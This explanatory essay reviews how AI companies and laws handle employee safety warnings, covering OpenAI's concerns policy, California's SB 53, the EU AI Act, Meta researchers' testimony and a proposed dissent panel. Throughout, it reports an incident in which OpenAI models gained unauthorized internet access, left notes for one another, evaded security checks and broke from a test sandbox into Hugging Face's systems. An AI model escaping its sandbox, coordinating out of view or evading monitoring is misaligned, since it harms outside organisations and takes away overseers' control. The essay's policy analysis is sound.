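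Safety concerns include gaps in testing, weak monitoring and new abilities that might be dangerous. OpenAI's Compliance team discusses each concern with experts on the subject. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, or conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

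The review is meant to determine whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, not whether they made the right decision. Before the Hugging Face breach, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring. The executives were the right decision makers, and they had answered. A reviewer might have closed the case on that basis, or might have asked whether the executives knew that the hacking tests ran without the monitoring used elsewhere. The policy allows either, but asking would have been much more useful.

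OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this approach. Safety staff often disagree in good faith, and a company can't open an investigation every time someone is overruled. But employees then need another way to challenge a bad decision, and the policy offers no appeal.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) assesses the revised policy. AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy, and it found that the new one at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the larger role for Compliance, since a company's lawyers have to protect the company and not the person reporting. It also praised the new reply times, but these appear only in the rules on misconduct, so OpenAI has no deadline for replying to an employee who raises a safety concern.

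AIWI still called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It also found that OpenAI had not explained how independent Compliance is from executives, whether employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court, or how anyone would measure whether the system works. It warned that these gaps might lead well-informed insiders to avoid the channel, especially if their concern involved senior leaders. AIWI assessed only the written policy, so OpenAI's practice may be better than the policy suggests.

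### Researchers who went to Congress

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about children's safety in virtual reality. Their case is about virtual reality and social media, not the dangers of advanced AI, but it is relevant because they alleged that Meta's reaction to an earlier disclosure had changed what its researchers could study.

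That earlier disclosure came in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies of Meta's effects on young people. The Washington Post reported that, according to current and former employees, Meta had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto research on young people's safety in virtual reality after the leak. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his little brother through a headset. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the team to delete the recording and the notes.

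Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The figure of 180 shows that research continued, but it doesn't refute the allegation. It leaves out any studies the lawyers rejected and any that researchers never proposed because they expected rejection. It also doesn't show whether lawyers changed the findings of the studies Meta approved.

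Later court records give the allegation some support, though they concern social media. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that it had not destroyed any findings. The judge was deciding which documents the other side could use and did not rule on whether Meta had harmed anyone.

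In November 2025, Reuters reported on a filing by US school districts that were suing Meta and other companies. The filing quoted internal documents about a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The school districts alleged that Meta then ended the research instead of publishing it. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed.

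If the researchers are right, Haugen's leak informed the public but also led Meta to produce less evidence of harm. Meta would be responsible for that reaction, but it is still a possible downside of outside disclosure. An AI company that feared leaks could similarly tell its staff to stop writing down their doubts about a model.

Former employees can also face large fines for speaking publicly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an arbitration order not to promote her memoir or disparage Meta. Meta argued that she had broken an agreement she signed when she left. The company told the institute that it was developing separate procedures for AI concerns, which would let staff report anonymously and would send every report to its Chief AI Officer.

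### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies that train the models that require the most computing power. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblowing rules are in the state's labor code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces.

The law protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A test engineer would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard something alarming might not. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct. OpenAI does not limit its Integrity Line to people who do this kind of safety work.

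A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

A weak signal is unlikely to meet the danger test. The OpenAI team that saw models leaving notes for each other in May 2026 would have struggled to describe a specific and substantial danger to the public. Showing a violation may be easier, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who knows that the company skipped an evaluation it had promised to run can report a violation without proving that the model is dangerous. This requirement gives companies'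 voluntary promises more force, but it also discourages companies from making them.

The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so an engineer who confided in a METR employee working in the same office might have no protection under this section.

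Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who raised a concern every month on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share the disclosures and their responses with their officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. A manager who rejects a concern raised through this channel therefore can't keep it from the board indefinitely.

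The board may learn of an employee's warning too late. An OpenAI team noticed its models' unauthorized internet access about 46 days before the models broke into Hugging Face. If directors receive reports every 91 days, they have about an even chance of receiving one within any given 46 days. The directors also don't have to answer the employee, and the company can use its monthly update to tell the employee that it has decided to do nothing.

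The rules on retaliation are stronger. Companies can usually offer another explanation for dismissing someone, and outsiders find these disputes hard to judge. For example, a Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel, which Google disputes. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Judges deciding whether to order a temporary remedy must also consider the "chilling effect" on other employees, which is one way retaliation can filter out warnings.

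Companies must separately report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits, protects employees in much the same way as California's law and also requires an anonymous reporting channel.

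### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and secure their models.

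Article 55 does not specify how many days companies have to report. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. The deadlines for a first report range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

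The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. Organizations must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, which SB 53 does not. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, this protection can apply if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

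The directive mainly protects people who report breaches of law, like the ordinary law the 2024 signatories complained about. But Article 55 makes managing systemic risks a legal duty, so failing to manage them can now be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's tool, but would probably have to rely on American law if an American employer retaliated.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell through the gaps

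Apparently neither California nor the EU clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A spokesperson said OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the breach.

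The California exclusion may be slightly narrower than this suggests. SB 53 also counts it as a critical incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out this behavior, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator could perhaps argue that the models' efforts to evade security checks met the definition. That argument is untested, which leaves a company much room to decide that it need not report.

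Whether EU rules cover the incident depends partly on which model was responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that providers' duties under Article 55 begin when they place a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, might have brought the incident within the rules, but only if the damage at Hugging Face was serious enough.

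This gap matters because companies are often still testing their most capable models, and outsiders know least about models at that stage. California requires developers to assess catrastrophic risks from models they use internally. But late amendments to SB 53 removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

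State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but that his work was not finished. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

The July breach would have been covered if companies had to report any unauthorized access to another organization's systems, including access by unreleased models. The message board in May and the alert in June would not have been, because the behavior staff saw had not harmed any outsider. Lawmakers could require companies to report signs like these too, but the Office of Emergency Services would need enough experts to recognize the few that mattered.

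### Federal law and figures on use

There is no equivalent federal law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report AI dangers or violations, including to their own employer, but it had not passed when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

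The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who tells a manager first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

AIWI cites figures suggesting that employees who report internally first face a higher risk of retaliation. In 2021, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, but people who reported internally first accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, they would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others. The figures probably describe different groups, so this ratio is only a rough guide. People who go straight to a regulator may also avoid retaliation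 because their employer never finds out who they are.

There is hardly any public data on how often AI employees use these channels. AIWI notes that Anthropic informally gave METR some information about the use of its reporting system. But the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it assessed a score of zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

Starting in 2027, California will publish yearly anonymized summaries of the safety incidents companies report and of the disclosures employees make to the attorney general. A low number of disclosures could mean either few dangers or little trust in the channel. It would help if companies also published how many concerns they received internally, how many were anonymous, and how often a review changed a decision.

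### A channel that must resolve the dispute

Most of these rules help an employee deliver a warning, but few require anyone to settle the disagreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a channel that would require this. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, but a company could use much of it.

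Several US agencies have dissent channels for staff who disagree with official decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissenting view from those that try to resolve the dispute. She recommends the second kind, which agencies generally use for technical disagreements. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews the case. Ideally, the panelists have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the result.

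The employee can also stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case for them. This could help with an ambiguous warning, because the surrogate can answer questions that a written report left open. But the details may still reveal who raised the case. If only four people worked on a test, their manager may easily guess which of them complained.

A panel reviewing the emails to OpenAI's executives would have faced the clear question of whether the company should monitor its hacking tests as closely as its other work. It could have looked at the cost, asked what might go wrong and given written reasons for its decision. It might still have sided with the executives, but only after examining their answer. In a company where everyone ultimately reports to the chief executive, at least one panelist should probably come from outside or answer to the board.

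Because a panel is too slow for an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, with increasingly senior approval needed to extend the pause. Toyota similarly lets production workers stop the line if they suspect a defect.

She acknowledges that someone could use the power to pause training to sabotage the project, claiming safety as the reason. Requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage. Fifty unnecessary one-hour pauses a year would take up about two days of training time, plus the time needed to restart, compared with the two weeks OpenAI lost in August 2026. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause and have a risk team decide quickly, but the team could then dismiss the warning.

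Leaks are a more serious concern for companies than for a classified government project, whose staff already work under strict secrecy. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, with good reason, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help a competitor or a criminal. But a panel can examine secret evidence without publishing it. A company that settles internal disputes fairly also gives its employees less reason to go to the press.

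The channel could also attract too many cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees, 1% of them file a case each year, and each case takes 20 hours from each of three panelists. The 50 cases would take 3,000 hours a year, about the working time of one and a half full-time employees. A large AI company could spare that time, but the people best qualified to judge a case would often have the least of it.

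If its caseload grew much larger, the panel would be tempted to raise its threshold for accepting cases. The company could reduce the load by asking employees to get a written answer from their manager before filing, unless they fear retaliation. That would settle some disputes, and the panel would begin the rest knowing both sides' reasons.
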